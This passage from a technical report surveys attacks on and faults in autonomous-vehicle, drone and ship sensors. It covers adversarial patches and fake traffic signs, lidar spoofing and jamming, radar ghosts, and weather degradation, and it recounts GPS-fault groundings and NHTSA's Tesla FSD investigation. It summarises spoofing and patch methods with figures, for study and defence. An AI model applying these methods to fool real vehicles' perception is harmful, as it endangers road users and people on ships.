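δ* = arg max E[ L( f(x ⊕ T(δ)), y ) ]

Here δ is the pattern, x is a scene, and T is a random change of viewing angle, distance, lighting and print quality. ⊕ means pasting the changed pattern into the scene, f is the network, y is the correct answer, and L measures how wrong the network's output is. E is the average over scenes and changes.

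That averaging makes the patch much weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the loss in simulated drone images, using a network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. A roof patch fitted to a single image made the network miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A patch that had to work on every vehicle, height and angle made it miss 6.5%. Restricting that patch to printable colours and details cut the figure to 3%.

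Movement makes the attacker's task harder because the image of the patch keeps changing. With the camera from the earlier examples, a 20-centimetre patch is 33 pixels wide at 10 metres but seven at 50 metres, where its fine detail blurs into a few blocks of colour. A pattern coarse enough to show up at 50 metres gives the attacker fewer ways to mislead the network at 10 metres.

The usual defence is adversarial training. Engineers generate the most damaging patches they can find during training and teach the network the correct answer anyway:

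min over w of E[ max over δ of L( f_w(x ⊕ T(δ)), y ) ]

where w stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The network learns to resist patches like those in its training, but a pattern of a different size, style or position may still work. Adversarial training also tends to cost some accuracy on ordinary images.

### Tests on commercial sign recognition

Most attacks on sign recognition have targeted networks that researchers trained themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to use stickers to hide signs from cars already on sale. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all driven by humans with sign recognition as an aid. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so the researchers made the stickers using two publicly available types of network and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars.

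The tests covered 30 combinations, using three published attacks, two sign types and the four cars. The attack never worked in 28 of them. The other two each hid a stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tried them on unfamiliar networks. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles an hour, so they provide little evidence about rain or motorway speeds.

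Wang and colleagues think one reason is that many cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory after it had been in view for a second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

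Suppose a car gets 20 independent glimpses of a sign. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each glimpse has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it in all 20. A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car at each glimpse has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of fooling it at least once. In practice, consecutive glimpses look similar, so the gap is usually smaller.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't keep signs in memory resisted every attack, and the car that two of the attacks worked on did keep them. Differences between the carmakers' networks and the public ones probably mattered too.

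In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make fake signs that people would take for logos or graffiti but that a neural network classifies as particular traffic signs. The fakes succeeded 97% of the time against the commercial systems of two leading car brands, and 83.3% on average in physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels. In the researchers' survey, 68% of participants recognized images from an earlier generator-based method as traffic signs, which makes those images closer to ordinary forgeries.

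The 7% and 97% figures measure different attacks, so they don't show that attacks improved in a year. Wang and colleagues tested hiding signs, and Ma and colleagues tested faking them, which a car's memory makes easier. The 97% figure also counts signs recognized, and whether a car then brakes depends on the rest of its software.

A carmaker can make fake signs less likely to work by requiring several sightings before the car accepts a sign. In the example above, requiring five sightings out of 20 cuts the fake's chance of success from 88% to 4%. But it raises the hiding attack's chance of success from 12% to 96%, because the car now has to detect the real sign five times. Checking signs against a map avoids that trade-off for permanent signs, and would let a car reject a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. It works less well for temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, which may be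 missing from the map.

### False and missing lidar points

Lidar measures distance by timing how long its pulses take to return, so an attacker who wants a false point 20 metres away has to deliver a pulse 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. To build a convincing shape, the attacker therefore has to know when and in which direction the lidar will fire next. An attacker who only records the lidar's pulses and sends them back can't make an object appear closer than the attacking device or in a different direction.

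An attacker also has to inject many points to fake a nearby object. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high returns about 90 points at 50 metres, 550 at 20 metres and 8,700 at 5 metres. At 5 metres it also spans 20 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faking an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult, and that faking a moving object farther away is more feasible.

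Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested attacks on nine lidar models. Against the VLP-16, an older sensor that most earlier studies had used, they injected more than 6,000 false points in the shape of a car or a person, compared with about 200 points in previous attacks. But they could fully control the shape only on the VLP-16. Many newer lidars vary their firing times at random, which scatters the false points towards or away from the sensor.

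The researchers then modelled how detection software responded to the scattered points. A ghost car fooled five detector designs in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but in an average of 16% to 34% with it. The training data mattered just as much. When they trained one design on five datasets, the ghost still succeeded 100% of the time with one dataset and 10% with another. The most vulnerable versions would report a car from as few as ten points. Removing that sensitivity would make real cars harder to spot from far away.

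Hiding an object takes less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, the lidar records some of those instead of the real echoes, and the object's points end up at random distances. Randomizing the timing of the lidar's own pulses gives little protection because false pulses arrive constantly. With this method, Sato and colleagues removed thousands of points from the scans of most of the newer lidars they tested, and made five real cars disappear from a detector's output for more than ten seconds.

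Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested lidar spoofing on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their roadside device aimed at the lidar on an approaching car up to 110 metres away. With the car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the device hid a pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

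Self-driving software was not controlling the car in those runs. In a separate test at walking pace, the software was in control and the vehicle hit an inflatable car. The road was also straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the lidar. These conditions limit how widely the result applies, but they are common enough on real roads that they offer little protection.

### Coded pulses

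Some lidars send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between them, and accept only echoes with the same gap. Manufacturers added this feature to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks many attacks. In the comparison of nine models, the flooding attack removed only about 2% of the points from a sensor with this feature.

For their road tests, Sato and colleagues developed a stronger attack that exploits partial knowledge of the lidar's scan. In the laboratory, it removed 96% of the same sensor's points across a window 20 degrees wide, enough to cover a pedestrian or a car at most distances. When they widened the window to 60 degrees, the attack removed 38%.

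On the road, they used this attack against a different coded lidar. At 60 kilometres an hour, it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. That 50% probably overstates the effect, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without any attack.

Researchers at Keio University added a second secret to the code. In Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues' (2026) *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, the lidar varies both the gap Δt between two pulses and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts an echo only if the measured values, Δt′ and r′, are close enough to what it sent:

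|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

Here τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. An attacker who matches the gap by chance will usually get the ratio wrong.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the defence saved 73% of the measurements under attack, compared with none without it. If the road tests are a guide, that would be enough, because attacks there seemed to fool the detector only when they removed at least 95% of a pedestrian's points. But Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice with pulses of different strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than running the complete system. They tested only the original flooding attack, not the stronger one.

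Their design does not cover an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses, which already carry the right code. Mirrors raise the same problem without electronics, because the pulses they reflect are also genuine and pass any code check. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to add objects to a lidar's picture and to remove them. A mirror creates false points in the same way as the shop window described earlier, and if no pulse returns, the lidar may miss the mirror itself. Longer codes also have a drawback, since the extra pulses either expose people's eyes to more laser energy or have to be weaker, which shortens the lidar's range.

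### Checks across sensors and time

Detecting that someone is flooding a lidar with false signals is easier than recovering what it should have detected. Each false point looks much like a real one, but software can raise an alarm because a whole region of randomly scattered points does not look like a street. By then, the shape of a pedestrian in that region is gone from the data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the scene from the receiver's full signal, before the lidar reduces it to points. Without such a method, the car has to rely on other sensors or slow down.

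Comparing lidar data with camera images exposes a ghost car where the camera shows empty road. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found a gap in that check. The researchers injected false lidar points directly behind a real car, along the same line of sight. Both sensors then detect a car in that direction and appear to agree, but the distance can be wrong. The physical experiment used a VLP-16 lidar and did not fully demonstrate the attack with both vehicles moving.

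Radar would be a better check here because it can confirm the distance. Software can also test whether the points are physically possible, since a solid car should block the laser from reaching anything behind it. The test needs some of the real car's points, so it may fail if the attacker removes them as well.

Comparing readings over time helps against sudden changes. *D-SLAMSpoof*, which presents an attack on cars and robots that locate themselves by lidar, also describes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of motion with the estimate from inertial sensors. The defence suppressed abrupt position errors, but it was hard to choose how much weight to give the check on an unfamiliar route.

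### Radar ghosts

Most car radars send a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns from distance R, the outgoing frequency has moved on, and the difference between the two is

f = 2RS/c

where c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the frequency rises. An attacker who sends the signal back with an extra delay of 100 nanoseconds makes an object appear 15 metres farther away than the attacker's device. Shifting the frequency can also change the apparent distance or speed.

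The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes radar attacks that researchers carried out on a Tesla Model S and on a Lincoln MKZ equipped for automated driving. The Lincoln tests included false signals meant to cause emergency braking and lane changes. Another attack system in the survey falsified distance and speed together, which defeats a simple check that the two are consistent. Attackers can also conceal a real object or jam the radar.

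The attacker's main obstacle is direction, because radar measures the angle at which a signal arrives. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) concludes that a spoofer has to be in the same lane as its target to be convincing. If the spoofer is 20 metres ahead in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, its signal arrives from about 10 degrees off centre. A ghost that it places 60 metres away will then appear about 10 metres to the side, well outside the car's lane and perhaps off the road. If the spoofer is in the vehicle directly in front, the ghost will appear in the car's own lane.

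Randomly varying the radar's signal makes the next transmission harder for an attacker to predict, much as random timing does for lidar, but it does not stop jamming. Comparing radar with a camera or lidar exposes many ghost objects in clear weather. The comparison is weakest in fog, where the other sensors may not have enough range to confirm or rule out a radar detection.

### Decoys, camouflage and patches on military targets

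Armies used decoys to deceive sensors long before anyone trained a neural network. A decoy copies the features that an observer looks for. If an inflatable tank has the right outline, a network that labels it "tank" is working as trained. An adversarial patch on a real tank can instead cause a misidentification by exploiting a quirk of the network, though a person would probably still see a tank with strange markings.

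| Method | Error it causes | Sensor it deceives | Effect on a human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | False positive | Camera, and others if it imitates heat or radar echoes | Often works |
| Camouflage | False negative | Camera, and thermal cameras if it also masks heat | Often works |
| Heat or radar imitation | False positive | Thermal camera or radar | Often works if the operator has no other sensor |
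| Adversarial patch | Either | Usually a camera with a particular kind of network | Seldom works |

A printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may be almost invisible to a thermal one. A wooden decoy tank looks right by day but lacks a warm engine, so its makers can add a heater. Metal reflectors can give a small object the radar echo of a much larger one.

Most of the field evidence involves decoys and human operators. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported a senior Ukrainian official's claim that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had filmed the copies, and people had chosen the targets. The figure comes from one side in a war and does not measure how a learned recognition system would have performed. Such a system might make the same mistake, since it would work from similar images.

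Evidence on patches comes from experiments, most of them digital. In Woo and Lee's (2026) *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasting an optimized patch on vehicle roofs cut a detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 56% to 6%. In the paper's own comparison, a random pattern of the same size cut the score to 20%, which is more than 70% of that loss. This suggests that roof patches work mainly by covering the roof, although the paper attributes the loss mainly to the optimized pattern.

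Shrestha and colleagues found something similar in their simulated drone images. Their patches never raised the success rate against any of four object detectors by more than 2.6 percentage points over a control decal of the same size. The patches worked much better against some networks that label every pixel, but the effect depended heavily on the drone's height and viewing angle. The success rate against one such network fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% above 50 metres, and from 29% when the drone was almost overhead to zero at angles beyond 60 degrees.

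Printed patches have given conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from theirs, but their test was too small to exclude a success rate of up to 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%. Woo and Lee report stronger effects in a table credited to an earlier study. A printed patch on a car's roof, seen from about 40 metres up, reduced a detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In a car park filmed from 60 metres, confidence stayed as high as 75% of normal in one test. The detector may still detect a car at reduced confidence, depending on its threshold.

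Painting the whole vehicle gives the attacker more surface to alter. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unrestricted patterns were highly effective against overhead detectors, while patterns practical enough to apply to a real vehicle were less effective. Combining the practical patterns with changes to the vehicle's shape recovered most of the lost effectiveness. The patterns came from computer-generated images, so they may not work on a real vehicle that is muddy and under trees.

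Adversarial training may help a weapon's network to resist patches, but it does little against a good decoy, which is built to look like the real thing. Comparing camera images with thermal or radar data exposes cheap decoys, but not ones that also imitate heat and radar echoes. Watching for longer may reveal that a tank never moves, but crews often keep real tanks still to avoid detection. Camouflage hides real tanks, and an army that lowers its detection threshold to find them will also mistake more tractors and lorries for tanks.

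## Sensors degraded by weather, damage and silent faults

An autonomous vehicle can fail to detect a pedestrian even when nobody is attacking its sensors. Thick fog weakens a lidar's echoes, a low sun turns part of a camera image white, and a loose cable can disconnect a satellite receiver from its antenna. Laser spoofing will affect few cars or ships, but nearly all of them encounter bad weather and worn parts. These faults are most dangerous when the sensor keeps sending data that looks normal.

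### How each sensor loses quality

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Echoes weaken, false points appear close by | Little effect |
| Rain and spray | Drops on the lens blur the image | Echoes weaken, spray returns false points | Heavy rain weakens and clutters echoes |
| Snow | Covers the lens and lane markings | Flakes return false points | Wet snow on the cover absorbs the signal |
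| Low sun | Pixels reach their maximum value | Background light shortens the range | None |
| Dirt and dried salt | Patches blur or go dark | The film weakens each pulse twice | Little effect unless thick and wet |
| Vibration | Image smears | Points shift | Bearings become less exact |
| Misalignment | Objects appear in the wrong direction | Same | Same |
| Ageing | Dead pixels, cloudy lens | Weaker laser | Weaker transmitter |

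Dirt on a lidar's window weakens each pulse twice, once on the way out and again on the way back. A film of salt that lets through 70% of the light leaves 49% of the echo.

Vibration matters most for small and distant objects. If the camera from the earlier examples turns at 10 degrees a second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the image smears by about three pixels, which is more than the two-pixel width of a pedestrian's leg at 200 metres. On a drone, the motors also shake the gyroscopes, and a vibration faster than the sampling rate can show up in the data as a slow rotation that isn't happening.

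A knock in a car park might turn a sensor by one degree, which would make an object 100 metres away appear 1.7 metres to one side, about half a lane. The sensor's own data still looks normal, and the error shows only when software compares that data with another sensor or a map. The fusion software may then report one object as two.

Ageing is harder to notice because no single day's data looks wrong. Lasers lose power, connectors corrode, and water in an antenna cable can weaken already faint satellite signals.

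### Lidar and radar in fog

Meteorologists define visibility V as roughly the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the sky falls to 2%. If fog removes light at a rate α per metre, then exp(−αV) = 0.02, so α is about 3.9/V. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog in both directions, and the echo from a surface at range R is proportional to

exp(−2αR)/R².

The R² term also applies in clear air, so exp(−2αR) is the fraction of the clear-air echo that remains in fog. When visibility is 200 metres, α is 0.0195 per metre, and a surface 50 metres away returns exp(−1.95), or 14%, of its clear-air echo. When visibility is 50 metres, the same surface returns exp(−7.8), or 0.04%.

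| Visibility | Echo from 50 m, compared with clear air | Range of a lidar that reaches 200 m in clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 14% | 61 m |
| 50 m | 0.04% | 26 m |

The lidar's range falls less steeply than the strength of the echo because a closer object returns much more light. But fog droplets near the lidar also create echoes by scattering some of each pulse straight back, and a unit that records only the strongest echo may report the fog instead of the car behind it.

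In daylight, light from an object crosses the fog only once on its way to a camera. At 50 metres, the camera keeps 38% of the contrast in the lighter fog and 2% in the thicker fog. At night, the camera loses much of that advantage because light from the headlights has to travel out and back, and it lights up the fog on the way.

Neither fog weakens radar much. A typical car radar has a wavelength of about four millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, and even the thicker fog removes well under a tenth of its echo from 50 metres. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so a downpour of 50 millimetres an hour removes about a third of that echo.

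Radar shows less detail than lidar or cameras. A radar that separates objects two degrees apart can't distinguish two that are less than 1.7 metres apart at 50 metres, unless their distances or speeds differ. A pedestrian standing beside a parked van may therefore merge with the van in the radar data. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart would separate them easily in clear air. A car with radar can detect that something is ahead in fog, but the radar does not replace the detail lost from the lidar or camera.

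### Why a silent fault is worse than an outage

Fusion software usually weights each source in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the source's stated typical error. If a ship has two sources of position, with stated errors of 1 metre and 2 metres, the first gets a weight of 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%.

The first source now develops an error of 10 metres. If it still reports an accuracy of 1 metre, the combined position is off by 8 metres. If it correctly reports an accuracy of 10 metres, its weight falls to about 4% and the combined error to 0.4 metres. If it stops working altogether, it contributes no error and the ship relies on the second source alone, which is much better than using the faulty source at its reported accuracy of 1 metre.

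An outage also prompts the software or crew to switch to a fallback, but a silent fault, like the one in the *Gettysburg*'s IFF, gives no such prompt.

Designers sometimes create silent faults by trying to avoid outages. When a navigation system loses its satellite signal, it can continue by dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This is useful for a few minutes under a bridge, but over several hours wind and current carry the ship away from the estimate while the screen still shows it on course. Both of the following groundings happened this way, on crewed passenger ships with no attack involved.

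### *Royal Majesty*, 1995

On 10 June 1995 the crewed cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

The GPS antenna cable had come away from its connector. The receiver lost its satellite signal at 12:52 on 9 June, less than an hour after departure. Apart from a brief recovery at 13:09, it ran on dead reckoning for the rest of the voyage, more than 33 hours, and kept sending a latitude and longitude to the autopilot. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have pushed the ship sideways at about a third of a knot, or roughly eight miles in a day.

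The receiver gave three signs of the change. It chirped like a wristwatch for a total of one second, and its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. It also marked its output as invalid. The officers understood the abbreviations but testified that they had not seen them on this voyage. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

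The autopilot did not act on the invalid mark. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting. STN Atlas said it learned during the ship's construction that a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio signals from land, would back up the GPS. Nobody told it that the GPS receiver would switch to dead reckoning instead.

The autopilot also checked the GPS position against its own estimate, calculated from heading and speed, and would have sounded a loud alarm if the two had been more than 200 metres apart. But the GPS receiver was now making the same calculation from the same kind of data, so the two positions agreed however far the wind pushed the ship, and the permanent failure did not set off the alarm. Short interruptions of the satellite signal had often set it off on earlier voyages because they made the GPS position jump.

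Officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the GPS. The Loran-C receiver was working and showed the true position after the grounding. The navigator had compared the two receivers about 20 minutes before the GPS failed, and they agreed to within a mile. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 the next day and found a difference of about a mile. His account is hard to believe, because the error had been building for more than 27 hours by then and was at least 15 miles a few hours later.

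The officers had other evidence of the ship's position, but they either interpreted it to fit the GPS or ignored it. The chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy 15 miles from that one, but glare on the water kept him from checking by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights, probably from radio towers on Nantucket, which were not normally visible from the traffic lanes. They then reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing. The echo sounder's alarm could have warned of shallow water, but somebody had left it set to zero metres instead of the usual three.

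An automatic log at the back of the bridge kept printing courses of 197 and 0 degrees while the ship was steering 336. Software could have detected that contradiction within minutes, but nobody had designed the system to check for it.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their poor training and the design of the bridge system. The design deserves more blame than its place in that list suggests. The officers would have known about the failure if they had read the screen, but the autopilot was supposed to detect a bad position, and its check could not work in this failure.

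### *Marco Polo*, 2023

A GPS receiver on the crewed ferry *Marco Polo* developed a fault at 02:00 on 22 October 2023, while the ship was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn in Sweden with 75 people aboard. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) found that alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems over the next ten minutes. The crew acknowledged all of them and took no further action.

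Unluckily, the watch was changing. The second officer knew that the receiver had lost its signal and noticed that the ship's other GPS receiver was working. He could have connected it to the navigation system with a switch at the chart table. He had seen the problem before, and he left the bridge assuming that his relief understood it. A seaman then told the third officer that one radar had no position. The third officer saw nothing wrong on his own screens and concluded that the fault affected only that radar.

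His screens looked normal because the electronic chart and the other radar had switched to dead reckoning. From about 03:00 the chart display showed the ship drifting two degrees to starboard, when it was drifting two to three degrees to port. At the ferry's 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees puts the displayed position off by another 1.2 to 1.5 nautical miles every hour. The planned route passed 0.8 miles east of the island of Hanö. The ferry passed west of the island in fog, while the chart showed it on the planned route.

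The ship struck a shoal at 05:13. The hull shook for about 20 seconds and the speed fell from 17 knots to 9, then recovered as the ship slid into deeper water. The master came to the bridge and checked the electronic chart, which still showed the ship on its route. The second radar displayed the position in a different colour with the words "Dead Reckoned", but its picture of the surroundings came from real echoes and was unaffected, so comparing that picture with the chart could have exposed the error.

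The wrong position on the chart made the accident harder to diagnose. The master turned towards what he thought was the channel into port and ran aground again at 05:24. The chart now showed the ship in 30 metres of water, drifting east at half a knot, so he concluded that it had lost propulsion. The crew noticed what looked like oil around the hull at 05:40, but the master did not call the Swedish maritime assistance service until 06:24. Nobody was injured, but the ship spilled heavy fuel oil along the coast. A week later it drifted off and grounded a third time.

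The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority blamed the ship's procedures for handling a loss of GPS and the crew's reliance on a single method of navigation. A louder alarm would have made little difference, because the main chart looked almost as trustworthy as before once someone had acknowledged the alarms. A display that drew a growing circle of uncertainty around the estimated position would have kept the warning in view. After three hours at 17 knots, a five-degree error would require a circle more than four miles in radius, large enough to cover both sides of Hanö.

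A GPS receiver can also fail while still reporting a position. In May 2022, as the crewed bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* was passing through the Great Barrier Reef, one of its three GPS units began reporting false positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. The chart display, the radars and AIS all used that unit. According to gCaptain's account of the Australian investigation, the ship came within 200 metres of a reef it should have cleared by about 1,500 metres before the pilot noticed a warning light on the reef and turned away. A traffic operator ashore had seen a grounding alert and dismissed it as an error.

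All three ships carried equipment that could have revealed the mistake. An uncrewed ship could cross-check its equipment automatically, without getting distracted during a change of watch. But if its designers left out those checks, there would be no crew aboard to notice the light on the reef.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using cameras alone, while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. When Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver.

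NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning of deteriorating camera performance until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

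A late warning is of little use. At 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes two seconds to react covers 60 metres before touching the brake.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which vehicles had the update or when they had received it. Tesla has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare.

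In its July 2026 *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's title does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

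An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). In August NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering a question about its efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. By early December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation, so it had raised concerns but had not found a defect.

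The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitoring can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the list excludes drives on which the software gave a timely warning. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA has asked for the missing figures, including how many degraded scenes the software detected and missed in Tesla's own tests.

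### Detectors on corrupted data

Researchers can measure part of the problem by taking clean recordings, adding artificial fog or snow, and running the same detector on both versions. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues did this for camera-based detectors with eight kinds of corruption. Kong, Liu and colleagues had published a similar benchmark for lidar, *Robo3D*, in 2023. The table gives results for one widely used detector from each:

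| Corruption | Camera detector (DETR3D), score out of 1 | Lidar detector (CenterPoint), score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 68.7 |
| Fog | 0.39 (down 7%) | 53.1 (down 23%) |
| Snow | 0.19 (down 55%) | 48.6 (down 29%) |
| Motion blur | 0.27 (down 37%) | 47.9 (down 30%) |
| Missing data | 0.29 with cameras lost (down 32%) | 49.9 with beams lost (down 27%) |

The camera detector kept an average of 71% of its clean score across all eight corruptions in its benchmark, and the lidar detector kept 80% in its benchmark. The difference does not show that lidar is more robust, because the two columns use different recordings and scoring methods. Both detectors date from around 2021, and newer ones score higher on clean data.

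The camera network lost only 7% of its score in simulated fog, which must have been much lighter than real fog with 50 metres of visibility. In real fog that thick, an object 50 metres away keeps only 2% of its contrast, and no network could be expected to lose so little of its score at that range. A percentage drop is therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same benchmark, but a carmaker can't use it to decide when a car should stop driving.

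### Self-monitoring, cleaning and confidence

The simplest monitors check that data arrives on time and within a normal range. They catch a cut cable, and a time stamp on each frame shows when a camera keeps sending the same picture. A camera with a dirty lens passes these checks because it still sends new, valid images.

Better monitors compare the data with what a healthy sensor should produce. Dirt on a lens stays in one place in the image while the scenery moves, so software can detect it once the car is moving. A sharp fall in lidar points may indicate fog. But an open plain also returns few points, and calm water returns hardly any, so the monitor has to distinguish an empty scene from a sensor that is failing to detect objects.

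A monitor that reports only "healthy" or "degraded" also omits the sensor's current range, which is what the planner needs most. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, half a second after it detects an obstacle. If the lidar's range has fallen to 61 metres, as in the lighter fog above, the car can stop in time from about 80 kilometres an hour. With a range of 26 metres, it has to slow to about 50 kilometres an hour to do the same. A monitor that measures range lets the car adjust its speed before an obstacle appears.

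False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor during 1% of driving time, and a monitor that checks once a minute flags 90% of the bad minutes and 2% of the good ones. In 100 hours, it gives 54 correct warnings and about 119 false ones. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings if more than two-thirds are false, while a driverless car would keep slowing down unnecessarily.

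Cars and ships use washer jets, blown air, wipers and heaters to clear whatever is on the sensor itself. These deal well with mud and salt as long as the fluid lasts and the nozzles don't freeze, but they don't help with fog or low sun. NHTSA makes the same distinction in its questions to Tesla, where it defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear and notes that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness.

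A detector's own confidence scores are a poor substitute for a monitor because, although they fall in bad conditions, they often don't fall enough. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures and found that the scores became less reliable as the corruption got worse. Correcting the scores on clean data did not solve the problem. Combining several separately trained networks worked best among the methods they compared, but those scores also became less reliable.

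A more basic problem with confidence scores is that a pedestrian the detector misses completely gets no score. A car with a detailed map can partly get around this by checking how many of the mapped signs and lampposts its sensors find. If it normally finds 95% of those within 80 metres and now finds 40%, its sensors have probably degraded, even if the objects it still detects get high scores. A ship can do the same with buoys and the coastline. But the check measures how well the sensors find large fixed objects, and they may stop detecting a kayak or a child much sooner.

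## How a sensor error becomes a collision or a wrongful strike

Most sensor errors do no harm. A false radar echo may vanish on the next sweep, and a camera may miss a parked car that is outside the vehicle's path. An error becomes dangerous if it lasts long enough for the software to act on it, involves something in the machine's path, and goes undetected by the other sensors and anyone supervising.

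In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a self-driving car crossing a junction without traffic lights 18,356 times. In 9,661 of those runs, they corrupted the list of objects that the perception software passed to the planner. The odds of a collision were about 0.01 without the added errors and 3.09 times as high with them, so more than 95% of the corrupted runs still ended without a collision. Missed objects multiplied the odds by 5.2, false objects by 2.2 and delayed information by 1.8.

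Errors that caused no collision still reduced the safety margin, as the average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 metres to 7.0. The comparison between types of error is more useful than the collision rates, because the simulated car had a deliberately simple planner and one collision in every 100 crossings would be intolerable on a real road.

### Tracing an error through the software

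Zhang and colleagues used 121 papers to build the System Error Propagation Graph, a diagram of how an attack on a sensor can lead to physical harm. Its nodes are attacks, errors in software components, and physical consequences such as a collision. An arrow from one node to another means the first can cause the second if a certain condition holds. An arrow can start from several nodes, since some attacks work only if two sensors are wrong together.

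The conditions depend on attributes of each node. A frame here is one complete set of sensor readings, and a car typically processes ten or more frames a second.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error | Uncontrollable outdoor conditions limit it to "medium" |
| Continuity | How reliably the error appears in frame after frame | Success in under 90% of frames limits it to "medium" |
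| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults | A small error may have no visible effect |
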